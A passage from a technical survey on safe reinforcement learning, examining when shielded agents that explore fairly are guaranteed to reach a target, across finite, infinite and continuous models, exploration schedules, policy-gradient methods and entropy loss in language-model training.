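The second row shows why reaching the target needs a more accurate model than avoiding bad states. An imaginary outcome can only make a safety shield more cautious, but it can make an unproductive region look productive by adding a path to the target that does not exist.

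Some errors in the list of transitions are harmless. If the model omits an outcome of go that leads to another state in the region, the agent is still safe and still has its path. The five-step proof works with two lists. The engineers use the first, which must contain every possible outcome, to check that no allowed action leads out of the region. They use the second, which must contain only possible outcomes, to check that every state has a path to the target. Any outcome they are unsure about goes on the first list but not the second. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues call for models of this kind, which overestimate what can happen for safety and underestimate it for liveness. They would also like to use such models to measure how much a shield interferes with the agent, and they describe this as a challenging problem for future work.

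Mistaking a very unlikely outcome for an impossible one, or the reverse, matters more than any other error in the probabilities. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) compares two chains that start in the same state. The first stays there with probability 1, and the second leaves for the target with probability ε at each step. The first chain reaches the target with probability 0, and the second reaches it with probability 1 for any ε > 0.

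If two models have the same transitions, the best achievable probability of success changes only gradually with the numbers. Chatterjee proves that it differs by at most

(1 + ε/η)²ⁿ − 1,

where ε is now the largest error in any probability, η is the smallest positive probability in one of the models, and n is the number of states. With ten states and η = 0.1, an error of 0.0001 changes the result by at most about 2 percent, while for an error of 0.001 the bound is already 22 percent. This matters for shields that tolerate a small risk. A success probability of exactly 1 does not change at all.

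Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to assume a model has the right transitions, because designers usually know which variables a step can change and have to estimate only the probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes the states and possible transitions as known. Its method estimates the probabilities while the agent learns and updates the shield to match.

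Data alone cannot always show which transitions are possible. If the action go succeeds with probability 1/1000, there is a 37 percent chance that a thousand attempts in a row will all fail. An engineer who has seen a thousand failures therefore can't tell whether the door is bricked up or only stiff, and whether a fair agent arrives depends on which it is.

Some wrong assumptions can be detected during operation. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, a mine pump must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Georgescu and colleagues' program monitors the environment for broken assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. If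 no controller could then meet all the requirements, it weakens those too. It then computes a new shield. This works for assumptions that a finite log can refute. No finite log can refute the assumption that go succeeds infinitely often if the agent keeps trying, so no monitor can report for certain that the door is bricked up.

Engineers who cannot decide between a few models can require a policy that works in all of them. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) studies this problem for a finite list of candidate models with the same states and actions. The policy must reach the target with probability one in every candidate, without knowing which is the true one. For example, suppose a room has an east door and a west door, and one of them is bricked up, but nobody knows which. A fair agent keeps trying both and gets out either way. More generally, if the allowed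 actions are safe in every candidate, and every candidate has a path of allowed actions from each state to the target, then the five steps apply to whichever model is true, and a fair agent reaches the target. The paths may differ between candidates. If the wrong door led into a pit, the shield would have to block both doors, and fairness would not help the agent get out.

### Infinitely many states

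A model with an unbounded counter or queue has infinitely many states. For example, an agent might move on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with 0 as its target. In every other state it has three actions, two that move it up by one and one that moves it down by one. There are no bad states, and the agent can reach the target from n in n steps by always moving down. Every state is therefore winning, and the region is productive.

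Suppose the agent picks one of the three actions uniformly at random at every step. Let h be the probability that it ever gets from a number to the next lower one. With probability 1/3 it does so immediately. With probability 2/3 it first goes up, and then has to come down twice. So

h = 1/3 + (2/3)h²,

which has the solutions 1/2 and 1. The smaller one is correct, because the agent moves up by 1/3 per step on average and may therefore never come back down. From n it has to come down n times, so it reaches the target with probability (1/2)ⁿ. Starting from 10, this is less than one in a thousand.

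In a finite MDP, this agent would be certain to reach the target, since it gives every action a probability of 1/3 and makes each choice with fresh randomness. Step 1 of the proof fails here because, on a run that misses the target, the agent drifts upwards and visits each number only finitely often, so no state recurs. Such a run is still fair, because fairness concerns only recurring states. An agent that always steps up is fair for the same reason, although it only moves away from the target. The proof for fresh random choices also fails, because it needs an upper limit on the length of the paths to the target, and here there is none.

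A badly chosen model can cause the same problem in the original room. Suppose an engineer adds a clock to the state, so that "in the room at step 5" and "in the room at step 6" become different states. The agent then never visits any state twice, so even an agent that always waits counts as fair.

The exact probabilities may affect whether a fair agent reaches the target in an infinite MDP, but not in a finite one. If two of the three actions led down instead of up, the agent that chooses uniformly would drift downwards and almost surely reach 0. *Decisive Markov Chains* (2007) studies which infinite chains behave like finite ones in this respect. It calls a chain *decisive* if it almost surely reaches either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. Every finite chain is decisive, but the upward-drifting walk is not, because it may never reach 0 even though 0 always remains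 reachable.

An infinite chain is decisive if it has a finite attractor, a finite set of states that the chain almost surely visits wherever it starts. Systems that send messages over unreliable channels have a finite attractor if each waiting message is lost with a fixed probability at every step. The more messages are waiting, the more of them the channel is likely to lose, so the queues keep returning to a small size. If a fair agent has a finite attractor, at least one state recurs almost surely, and the other four steps of the proof then hold unchanged.

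### Topological fairness

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, as does the wind that disturbs it, so the robot will almost surely never return to exactly the same state. This makes the definition of a fair agent too easy to satisfy, because every agent counts as fair when no state recurs. The definition is also too hard to satisfy, because if an agent that can steer at any angle did return to one state infinitely often, it could not take every action there. There are uncountably many angles and only countably many steps in a run.

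Dividing the space into cells and treating each cell as a state hides the agent's exact position, much as a belief support hides the actual state. If the door opens only from the left half of a cell, an agent can push infinitely often in that cell, always from the right half, and never get out.

Nazeri and colleagues found a definition of fairness that needs no cells. It applies to the disturbances from the environment and not to the agent's choices. In their systems, the state at the next step is

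x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k),

where x(k) is the current state, u(k) is the action that the controller picks from a finite list, and w(k) is a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent and all have the same distribution. They lie in a bounded set W, and their density is positive almost everywhere in W. The set of possible next states is therefore always a copy of W, shifted to f(x(k), u(k)).

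Each individual next state has probability zero, so Nazeri and colleagues use open balls, which are intervals on a line and discs in a plane. They use only the countably many balls with rational centre coordinates and a rational radius. A ball is *enabled* at a step if every point in it is a possible next state. A run is *topologically fair* if it infinitely often enters every ball that is enabled infinitely often. In a finite space, single states can replace balls, and the definition becomes classical strong fairness.

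Their first theorem states that a run is topologically fair with probability one, whatever the controller does. The proof finds a minimum probability for each ball:

1. Let r be the ball's radius, and divide the space into cubes with diameter r/2. Since W is bounded, only finitely many whole cubes fit inside it. Each has a positive probability, so there is a smallest one, p.
2. Whenever the ball is enabled, the disturbances that lead into it form a ball of the same radius inside W. The cube that contains the centre of this second ball fits inside it, so the next state lies in the original ball with probability at least p.
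3. By the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma, a run on which the ball is enabled infinitely often therefore almost surely enters it infinitely often.
4. There are countably many balls, so the exceptions for all of them together have probability zero.

The proof depends on the disturbance set W but not on how the disturbances are distributed within it, so an engineer can rely on topological fairness without knowing the distribution.

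### Three winning domains

For any goal, Nazeri and colleagues compare three sets of starting states:

- The adversarial domain contains the states from which some controller succeeds on every run, whatever disturbances an opponent picks from W.
- The fair domain contains the states from which some controller succeeds on every topologically fair run.
- The almost-sure domain contains the states from which some controller succeeds with probability one.

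If a controller can win from a state against any opponent, it can also win from there against a fair opponent, because it has fewer runs to handle. If it can win against a fair opponent, it can also win with probability one when the opponent moves at random, because fair runs have total probability one. In finite games, the states that are winning against a fair opponent and against a random one are the same for all the usual goals in temporal logic, but the states that are winning against any opponent can be a smaller set. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (2022) uses this to replace games with random moves by games against a fair opponent, which simplifies the computation. In continuous spaces, all three sets can differ.

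An example of the first gap is a system on a line where the next state is always a uniformly random point between −1 and 1, and the target is the interval from 0 to 1/2. Each step hits the target with probability 1/4, so the system almost surely reaches it. An opponent could pick −1 forever, but that run is unfair because it never enters the interval from 1/8 to 3/8, which lies inside the target and is enabled at every step.

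The second gap comes from drift. Suppose the system starts at 0 and repeatedly adds a uniformly random step between −0.1 and 0.5, and the target is the interval from 0.5 to 2. The average step is 0.2, so the system almost surely moves arbitrarily far to the right. No step is longer than 0.5, so the system cannot jump over the target and reaches it with probability one. The run on which every step is −0.1 moves left forever and never reaches the target, but it is topologically fair. The set of possible next states moves left with it, so each interval is enabled only finitely often and the fairness condition holds trivially. The starting point 0 therefore belongs to the almost-sure domain but not to the fair domain.

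No fairness condition based on W alone could close this gap. If we keep the same range of steps but make those near −0.1 much more likely, so that the average step is negative, the system may drift left forever with positive probability. The range of possible steps therefore can't determine whether the system arrives. The walk on the whole numbers has the same difficulty.

### Computing the fair domain

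For reach-avoid goals, Nazeri and colleagues also give a procedure that computes the fair domain. It resembles the one for finite MDPs. Starting from the target, it builds up layers of safe states in which some action keeps every possible next state inside the current candidate region and gives a set of positive size from which the next state may fall into an earlier layer. It then shrinks the candidate region to the states it has collected and repeats until nothing changes. The result is exactly the fair domain, together with a controller that needs no memory, provided that

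- the safe set is bounded,
- W is a box,
- the system and the sets have reasonably simple formulas, and
- the procedure stops after finitely many rounds.

The safe set has to be bounded because of drift. In one of their examples, the system moves in a plane where everything is safe. If its vertical coordinate is positive, the next state is certain to lie in the target. Otherwise the system moves about three units to the right and gets a new random vertical coordinate. The procedure declares the whole plane winning, but on one fair run the vertical coordinate is always 0 and the system moves right forever. (With random disturbances the vertical coordinate is positive half the time, so the system does reach the target almost surely. The procedure's answer is wrong only for the fair domain.)

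Nazeri and colleagues tried the procedure on three systems in the plane. The first halves each coordinate at every step. The second rotates the state by about 37 degrees and shrinks it by a quarter. In the third, the controller moves an object along a line by choosing its acceleration. The ranges in the table apply to both coordinates unless otherwise noted.

| System | Actions | Safe set | Target | Disturbance |
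|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | one | −2 to 2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Damped rotation | one | −10 to 10 | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Moving object | accelerate by −1, 0 or 1 | position −8 to 8, speed −2 to 2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.25 to 0.25 |

In all three systems, the disturbance is larger than the target, so an opponent can always push the system past it. The adversarial domain is therefore only the target. In the halving system, the target is 4 percent of the safe set, and the fair domain is the whole safe set. In the other two, the fair domain covers a large part of the safe set.

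For the moving object, Nazeri and colleagues also ran an existing method that divides the space into a grid and solves a fair game on the cells. The share of the fair domain that it certified depended erratically on the grid:

| Grid | Share of the fair domain certified |
|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 0% |
| 45 × 45 | 97.6% |
| 50 × 50 | 0% |
| 55 × 55 | 97.5% |

The method certifies nothing on the 40 × 40 and 50 × 50 grids because no cell lies entirely inside the target. If the grid covers exactly the safe set, an even number of cells along an axis puts a cell boundary at position 0. The cells on either side are then 0.4 wide on the first grid and 0.32 wide on the second, but the target extends only 0.2 in each direction from 0.

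### Agents with continuous actions

These theorems guarantee that the controller that the procedure computes reaches its target, but not that every fair agent does. Topological fairness restricts only the disturbances, so a controller that always accelerates away from the target also produces topologically fair runs.

Replacing points with balls also works for an agent's actions. Many reinforcement-learning agents with continuous actions draw each action from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) whose mean and spread depend on the state and on what the agent has learned. Each exact action has probability zero, so we can only require the agent to keep choosing from every small range of actions. For example, a robot that draws its steering angle from a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 10 degrees picks exactly 20 degrees with probability zero, but an angle between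 19 and 21 degrees with probability about 1.1 percent. If the mean stays within fixed limits and the spread stays between two fixed positive values, every range of angles has a positive minimum probability, whatever the agent has learned. The conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that the agent almost surely keeps choosing from each range.

To guarantee arrival, those ranges must also contain actions that bring the agent closer to the target. A robot that can get out only at exactly 20 degrees almost surely never does, even though a path to the target exists, whereas a gap two degrees wide gives it a real chance at every attempt. It is enough that from every position in the region, and after any history, the agent reaches the target within N steps with probability at least some fixed c > 0. It then arrives almost surely, by the same argument as for an agent that makes fresh random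 choices. That argument works in finite, infinite and continuous spaces, but c must stay the same throughout learning. An agent whose spread shrinks towards zero as it becomes more confident may not meet this condition.

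## Whether reinforcement-learning agents are fair

Junges and colleagues observe that a policy that randomises over all its actions is fair, and conclude that "most reinforcement learning policies are therefore fair". Carr and colleagues give a similar example, a policy that takes every allowed action with positive probability. Both are right about an agent that sees its state and follows one fixed rule in each state, because its positive probabilities then have a smallest value. But a learning agent keeps changing its probabilities, usually to favour the actions that have earned the most reward so far. An action's probability can stay positive forever and still shrink so fast that the agent eventually stops taking it.

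### How fast exploration may fade

Each time an agent visits a state s, it has some probability of choosing an allowed action a, given everything that has happened so far. By the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent almost surely takes a in s infinitely often if these probabilities sum to infinity over all visits, and only finitely often if their sum is finite. An agent is therefore fair with probability one exactly when this sum is almost surely infinite for every state it visits infinitely often and every action allowed there.

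In the room, where going succeeds half the time, we can compare three agents that differ only in how likely they are to go at step t. The table gives the probability that each is still in the room:

| Steps | Goes with probability 1/(t+1)² | Goes with probability 1/(t+1) | Goes with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.011 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
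| 1,000,000 | 0.72 | 0.0011 | practically 0 |

The probabilities 1/(t+1)² add up to only 0.64, so the agent may never arrive. With probabilities 1/(t+1), the sum is infinite and the agent arrives almost surely. In this second case, its chance of still being in the room after T steps is the product of the factors 1 − 1/(2(t+1)), which is close to 1.13/√T for large T. The average arrival time is the sum of these chances over all T, which is infinite. An agent can therefore be fair and reach its target with probability one, yet still need infinitely many steps on average.

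The sum runs over the visits to one state, not over all steps. Suppose a hall leads to the room, and the agent prefers to stay in the hall and to return there whenever it is in the room. In either place, it departs from this preference at step t with probability 1/(t+1). These probabilities add up to infinity, so it enters the room infinitely often. But to try the exit, it has to depart from its preference twice in a row, first to enter the room and then to take the exit. The chance of doing so from step t is 1/((t+1)(t+2)), and these chances add up to 1/2. Therefore, with probability at least 1/2, the agent never tries the exit even though it visits the room infinitely often.

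The agent becomes fair if it counts its visits to each state separately and explores with probability 1/(n+1) on the nth visit. The sum of these probabilities over its visits to the room is then infinite, however rarely it enters.

### Agents that estimate values

A Q-learning agent that always takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, may never explore enough to correct its mistakes. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) studies this for bandits, which are learning problems with a single state where each action gives a random reward. It proves that, in its setting, a greedy agent will with probability one take only one action from some point on, and is therefore unfair.

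The most common remedy is ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action it rates highest. If a shield allows m actions, the agent picks each with probability at least ε/m. When ε is constant, this lower bound is fixed, so the agent is fair and would reach its target even if it could not observe its state. In the room with ε = 0.1, the agent leaves after 40 steps on average, even if it rates waiting higher (last column of the table).

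Constant exploration reduces reward, however, and can even change which action is best. Singh and colleagues describe an example with three states in which one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, these values fall to 58.6 and 58.8. The second action is then better because the first leads to a state where a random choice can lose a lot of reward. Engineers therefore often reduce the exploration rate, ε, during training.

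*Reinforcement Learning* recommends letting ε vanish "gradually", but this does not specify a rate. Singh and colleagues give a precise rule in which the agent explores with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, for some constant c between 0 and 1. The agent's choices become greedy in the limit, but it keeps exploring in every state it visits infinitely often. An agent can therefore be fair even if its policy converges to an unfair one.

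The rule can be very slow, though. Suppose c = 0.9 and the agent prefers to wait. When the agent chooses at random, it picks go only half the time, and going succeeds only half the time, so the agent leaves on its nth step with probability 0.225/n. After a million steps, it still has about a 4 percent chance of being in the room.

Other exploration rules pass or fail by the same test:

- Boltzmann exploration chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value. If β stays fixed and the estimates stay within fixed limits, every action keeps a minimum probability. To make the choices greedy in the limit, Singh and colleagues let β grow like the logarithm of the number of visits n, divided by a scale factor. If that factor is the largest difference between the estimates in the state, the worst of m actions has a probability of at least 1/(mn),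 so the sum is infinite.
- Rank-based exploration gives the best-looking action one fixed probability, the runner-up another, and so on. It is fair if even the lowest rank has a positive probability.
- A mixture of a uniformly random policy and the best policy found so far can also work with a shrinking random part. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a mixture and proves that the agent almost surely visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

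An agent can also explore without randomness, by adding a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, but the formula for the bonus matters. Suppose again that each attempt to go loses 1 point and arriving earns 1, so that going is worth −0.5 and waiting 0, and that the agent knows these values. If an action it has tried n times gets a bonus of 1/√n, then after four attempts the score of go is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The score of wait is always slightly above 0, so the agent never goes again. With probability 1/16, all four attempts fail and the agent stays in the room forever.

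Now let the bonus be √(ln N / n), where N is the total number of steps so far. While the agent neglects an action, n stays the same and N grows, so the bonus grows without limit. The agent eventually has to try the action again, so it has no unfair runs. It goes about 20 times in its first thousand steps, unless it gets out sooner.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that deliberately travels to state-action pairs it has neglected. The time it spends on this up to step t grows at most logarithmically in t, so the share of its steps spent exploring shrinks toward zero. Its estimates still converge to the correct values because it keeps returning to every pair. Such an agent suits verification better than ε-greedy exploration, which has to reach a neglected state before it can try anything there.

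*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) claims that ε-greedy agents violate the infinite-exploration condition in large or continuous environments. This is not quite accurate for large finite environments, where an agent with a constant ε remains fair but may need an extremely large number of steps to explore. In continuous environments where no state recurs, the condition holds trivially.

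### Policy gradients that commit to one action

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and many of them have no separate schedule for exploration. In the simplest version, each action a has a number θ(a), and the agent chooses a with a probability π(a) proportional to e^θ(a). This is called a softmax policy. After the agent takes action a and receives reward R,

- θ(a) rises by η(1 − π(a))R, and
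- θ(b) falls by ηπ(b)R for every other action b,

where η is the learning rate. Every action always has a positive probability, as in Carr and colleagues' example of a fair policy. But nothing in the definition keeps these probabilities above a fixed bound.

A popular variant, the natural policy gradient, divides its update by the probability of the chosen action, so it makes much larger changes after unlikely choices. Both variants often subtract a fixed or estimated number, the *baseline*, from the reward, so only rewards above it make an action more likely.

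Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond variance reduction* that an agent trained with the natural gradient can, with positive probability, take the worse of two actions forever. Their theorem assumes that one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, that the learning rate is fixed, and that the baseline is fixed below 0.

We can work this out for the room. Suppose going earns 1 and waiting earns 0, so the reward favours leaving. The agent starts with even odds, learns after every step with η = 1, and uses a baseline of −1. (This is the same as having no baseline and paying 2 for going and 1 for waiting.) Since 0 is above the baseline, each wait makes the next one more likely. Let p be the probability of going, and let the agent store the single number θ = ln(p/(1−p)). A wait lowers θ by 1/(1−p) under the natural gradient, but only by p under the plain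 one. If the agent has done nothing but wait, this leads to the following numbers:

| Waits so far | Natural: probability of going next | Natural: probability of having only waited | Plain: probability of going next | Plain: probability of having only waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.422 | 0.237 | 0.220 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.412 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
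| 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.412 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

Under the natural gradient, each further wait divides the odds of going by at least e ≈ 2.7, so the probabilities of going have a finite sum. With probability 0.41, the agent never goes, although going would have earned it more. Under the plain gradient, the changes shrink as the probability p of going shrinks, and p falls only like 1/t. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent almost surely goes at some point. The chance that it has not gone after T steps is roughly 0.6/T, so the average wait is again infinite.

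In an experiment with the same rewards and baseline, Chung and colleagues ran the natural gradient 100 times for 200 steps at each of three learning rates. Between 5 and 22 percent of the runs settled on the worse action, with more failures at higher learning rates. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure in this problem, because the reward for waiting is then below the baseline, so waiting makes going more likely. But they prove that in a problem with three actions, even the baseline that minimises the random variation of the updates can lead the agent to settle on the wrong action.

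In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turn this into a general test. The test supposes that the agent happens to take the same action a at every step, and measures how quickly the learning rule drives the total probability of all other actions, 1 − π(a), to zero. If this probability falls like 1/t^α, the *committal rate* is α. For problems with a single state, fixed positive rewards and one best action, they prove that an algorithm which almost surely finds the best action must have a committal rate of at most 1 for every worse action. The natural gradient has an infinite committal rate and can converge to any action with positive probability. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1.

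This follows from the sum condition, because the numbers 1/t^α have a finite sum exactly when α is greater than 1. A committal rate of exactly 1 doesn't determine whether the sum is finite, because probabilities that fall like 1/t and like 1/(t(ln t)²) both have that rate, but only the second have a finite sum.

Mei and colleagues want their algorithms to find the best action, which is a different aim from fairness. An agent that never learns and keeps choosing by coin toss fails by their standard but is perfectly fair. They also describe a natural gradient with a specially chosen baseline that almost surely finds the best action, exponentially fast. That agent is unfair because it soon abandons all other actions. In a state that the agent visits at every step, no fair agent can converge on a single fixed action much faster than 1/t. Fairness therefore limits how fast such an agent can learn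 to behave well, as well as how it may explore.

It is less certain how far these results apply to the algorithms that engineers use. Mei and colleagues argue that PPO and TRPO, two widely used policy-gradient methods, are based on the natural gradient, and that this explains why they succeed with some random seeds and fail with others. But PPO and TRPO also limit the size of each update and learn from batches of steps, and the theorems don't fully cover either feature. The theorems show that we can't assume such agents are fair, but they don't prove that all of them are unfair.

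### What is known about the plain softmax gradient

Convergence guarantees for the plain gradient have become stronger. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that, with a small constant learning rate, the expected loss of reward compared with the best action is at most C/t after t steps, though the constant C can be very large after a bad start. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that the policy almost surely converges to the best action at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward.

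The first step is to prove that the agent almost surely takes at least two actions infinitely often. Suppose it took only action i infinitely often. The probabilities of all other actions would then have a finite sum, by the sum condition. Each change in a parameter is proportional to one of these probabilities or to a reward from one of finitely many steps, so all the parameters would stay bounded. Then the probability of every action would stay above a positive minimum, and the agent would take every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

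This means that an agent with two actions is fair, but the theorem does not show whether an agent with more than two keeps taking all of them. The theorem also covers only bandits, so it does not establish fairness in an environment with several states, where the agent's choices determine which states it visits.

The theorem also does not establish how soon the agent recovers from a bad start. *Small steps no more* reports an experiment with four actions whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly found the best action. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still stuck near a worse action, as were three of the ten at 1,000. According to the theorem, even these runs almost surely recover eventually.

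Later work has extended the result in several directions:

- *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) treats bandits in which actions share parameters through common features. The best action still wins, provided that the features satisfy certain conditions.
- *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves almost sure convergence at any fixed learning rate for a version in continuous time, again if all average rewards differ.
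- Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the total reward that the agent loses within a given number of steps. The bound requires a learning rate roughly proportional to the square of the smallest difference between the best action and any other, a requirement that Lattimore calls disappointing. If that difference is ten times smaller, the learning rate has to be about a hundred times smaller, as long as the largest difference stays the same.

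The room shows how weak an almost-sure guarantee can be in practice. Suppose each attempt to go has a reward of −1, arriving again has a reward of 1, waiting has a reward of 0, and there is no baseline. Because the update is proportional to the reward, waiting leaves the probability p of going unchanged. There is therefore almost surely a next attempt, and the agent almost surely leaves. But each failed attempt lowers the log-odds of going by 2η(1−p). With η = 1, once p is small, each failure divides the odds of going by about 7.4, while the chance that the next attempt also fails is 1/2. The expected wait grows faster with each failure than the probability of reaching it shrinks, so the average time until the agent leaves is infinite.

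### Entropy bonuses and added noise

Some algorithms reward the agent for staying unpredictable. They measure this by the *entropy* of its choice, which is the sum of −π(a) ln π(a) over all actions, where π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to take one action, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it is equally likely to take either of two actions. It is about 0.056 if one of two actions has a probability of 99 percent.

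For a single decision between actions with values Q(a), the policy that maximises average value plus τ times entropy makes π(a) proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ). This is Boltzmann exploration with a fixed β = 1/τ. If τ is fixed and the values are bounded, every action has at least some positive minimum probability, so an agent that follows this policy is fair.

The minimum probability may be too small to matter. If waiting is worth 0 and going is worth −0.5, then with τ = 0.1 the agent goes about once in 150 steps. With τ = 0.01, it goes about once in 5 × 10²¹ steps, which at one step per second is far longer than the age of the universe. A computer might never choose such an action, because many random number generators return only multiples of 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. The theorem about fair agents applies to the mathematical policy, but not necessarily to the program that implements it.

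An entropy bonus also doesn't guarantee each action a minimum probability while the agent is still learning. The bonus changes which policy is best, but an update can overshoot that policy, and engineers may lower the bonus's weight, τ, as training goes on.

Other methods learn a deterministic policy, which assigns one action to each state, and add random noise to the action during training. Bounded noise can permanently rule out whole ranges of actions, while Gaussian noise with a fixed spread does not. If a robot's policy is to steer straight ahead and the noise never exceeds 5 degrees, the robot will never try steering at 20 degrees.

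### How much randomness training removes

Researchers who train large language models by reinforcement learning have measured entropy closely. Here each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the state is the text so far. *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines a model's entropy as the average over all the tokens it generates, and describes how performance rises as entropy falls. It quotes an empirical formula by Cui and colleagues for this exchange:

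R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is the model's performance, H its entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a is positive, performance is highest at H = 0, where the model no longer makes any random choices. Suppose a model starts with an entropy of 1. By the formula, it has made 62 percent of its possible gain when entropy has fallen to 0.5, and 94 percent when entropy has fallen to 0.1.

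Entropy tends to fall early in training. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) reports that in experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, entropy fell during a first stage of rapid improvement, before a plateau with only marginal gains. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy falls faster on prompts similar to the training data than on others. It also finds that entropy is influenced by how tightly the algorithm limits each update, how many updates it makes from the same batch of data, and how varied the training data are.

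*UloRL* (2025) traces the loss of entropy to tokens that the model has already mastered. In its experiments, the entropy of three models fell steadily under ordinary training. Entropy rose instead when training on correct answers left out tokens to which the model already gave a probability above 0.99. The fall under ordinary training resembles the case of the agent that keeps waiting, where each repetition of a likely action makes that action more likely.

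Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that many policy-gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy, and that even numerical precision has a significant effect on it. They propose two methods to control entropy. Models trained with these methods stayed more varied, had better final performance and were easier to train further on new tasks. The formula by Cui and colleagues therefore seems to describe ordinary training rather than a trade-off that every method must make.

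None of these experiments tests fairness directly. The state is the text so far, which gets longer with every token, so a state can recur only if the model starts again from the same prompt. An agent can also have low entropy and still be fair. The agent that alternates between waiting and going has zero entropy at every step, and the entropy of an agent that goes with probability 1/(t+1) tends to zero, yet both are fair. The measurements do show that ordinary training can remove most of an agent's randomness within a single run, so an engineer who relies on that randomness for progress has to preserve it deliberately.

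### When exploration ends

After training, the agent is put into use with a fixed policy. The case for fairness is stronger if the agent still draws its actions at random from a softmax policy. Suppose a neural network assigns each of m actions a score between −L and L. Then every action has a probability of at least e^(−2L)/m, whatever the agent has observed. For L = 5 and four actions, this is about one in 90,000. Such an agent meets the condition of fresh random choices with a fixed lower bound, so it reaches its target even if it can't observe its state. Junges and colleagues' remark is entirely correct in this case.

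Many agents stop exploring after training and always take the action with the highest value or probability. *Learning with Value-Ramp* (2016) defines two kinds of run. An *exploring* run satisfies a fairness condition like that of Ameloot and Van den Bussche, which covers every available action. In a *greedy* run, the condition covers only the actions the agent currently prefers. If each state has one strictly best action, a greedy agent takes only that action, so fairness over all available actions fails wherever a state with another available action recurs.

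A greedy agent in the room therefore either always goes or always waits, even if it was fair throughout training. A proof that the learning agent is fair does not establish which policy the engineers will end up with.

Carr and colleagues report an agent that learned to stand still. In their environment Avoid, a robot has to cross a grid to the opposite corner while other robots patrol it. The robot gains 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 for being caught, and loses 1 for every step. The best possible average is 991, but the agent settled at −100. It stayed in a corner that the patrols could not reach, losing 1 point per step until the episode ended after 100 steps.

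The passage doesn't state whether this agent had a shield, but it discusses agents that learn without any knowledge of the model, so this one probably had none. Its behaviour also makes sense without one. If it crosses successfully with probability q and is otherwise caught, its average reward is roughly 991q − 1,000(1−q), which is better than the −100 for staying in the corner only if q is above 45 percent. An agent that hasn't yet learned to cross that reliably does better by staying put. With a correct shield, it could never be caught, and even a slow crossing would earn more than standing still. The example therefore shows how reward can teach an agent to wait in a safe place, rather than a failure of shielding.

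It also doesn't show that the agent was unfair in the mathematical sense. A softmax policy might still have left the corner once in a million steps, and episodes of 100 steps would not reveal this.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* describes an agent that is greedy by design. Before each step, its planner simulates 40,000 futures from the current situation. A bonus of the same form as √(ln N / n) keeps the planner exploring rarely tried actions in these simulations. The agent then executes the action with the highest estimated value. Fairness concerns only the actions the agent executes, so the exploration in the simulations does not count towards it.

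The researchers' guarantee of arrival nevertheless requires only that the agent stay in a productive winning region, and their own results suggest that this isn't enough. In one version of their environment Refuel, a robot has to cross a 9 × 9 grid without running out of energy. Arriving earns 1,000 points, and moving, waiting and refuelling cost between 1 and 3 points each. They tested two ways of combining the planner with a shield for the same winning region:

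| How the shield enters the planning | Average return over ten runs | Unsafe states visited |
|---|---|---|
| It removes unsafe actions only from the agent's next choice | −261.6 | 0 |
| It also removes unsafe actions from the simulated futures | 904.5 | 0 |

Both agents stayed safe and always had an open path to the target. Given the average of −261.6, most runs very likely ended without reaching it, although the paper does not report how many did. The researchers suggest that the first agent misjudges its options because the futures it simulates include unsafe actions that it cannot take. Even if that explanation is wrong, the difference must come from how the agents chose among the allowed actions, because both had the same winning region.

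The guarantee could still hold if the randomness of the simulations made the planner fair, but the paper does not argue this. An action that is usually second-best may occasionally get the highest estimate by chance, and the agent will then take it. The planner would be fair if every allowed action had at least some fixed chance of being chosen this way at every step. However, more simulations make the estimates more accurate, so they would tend to make such mistakes rarer.

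## How long a fair agent takes

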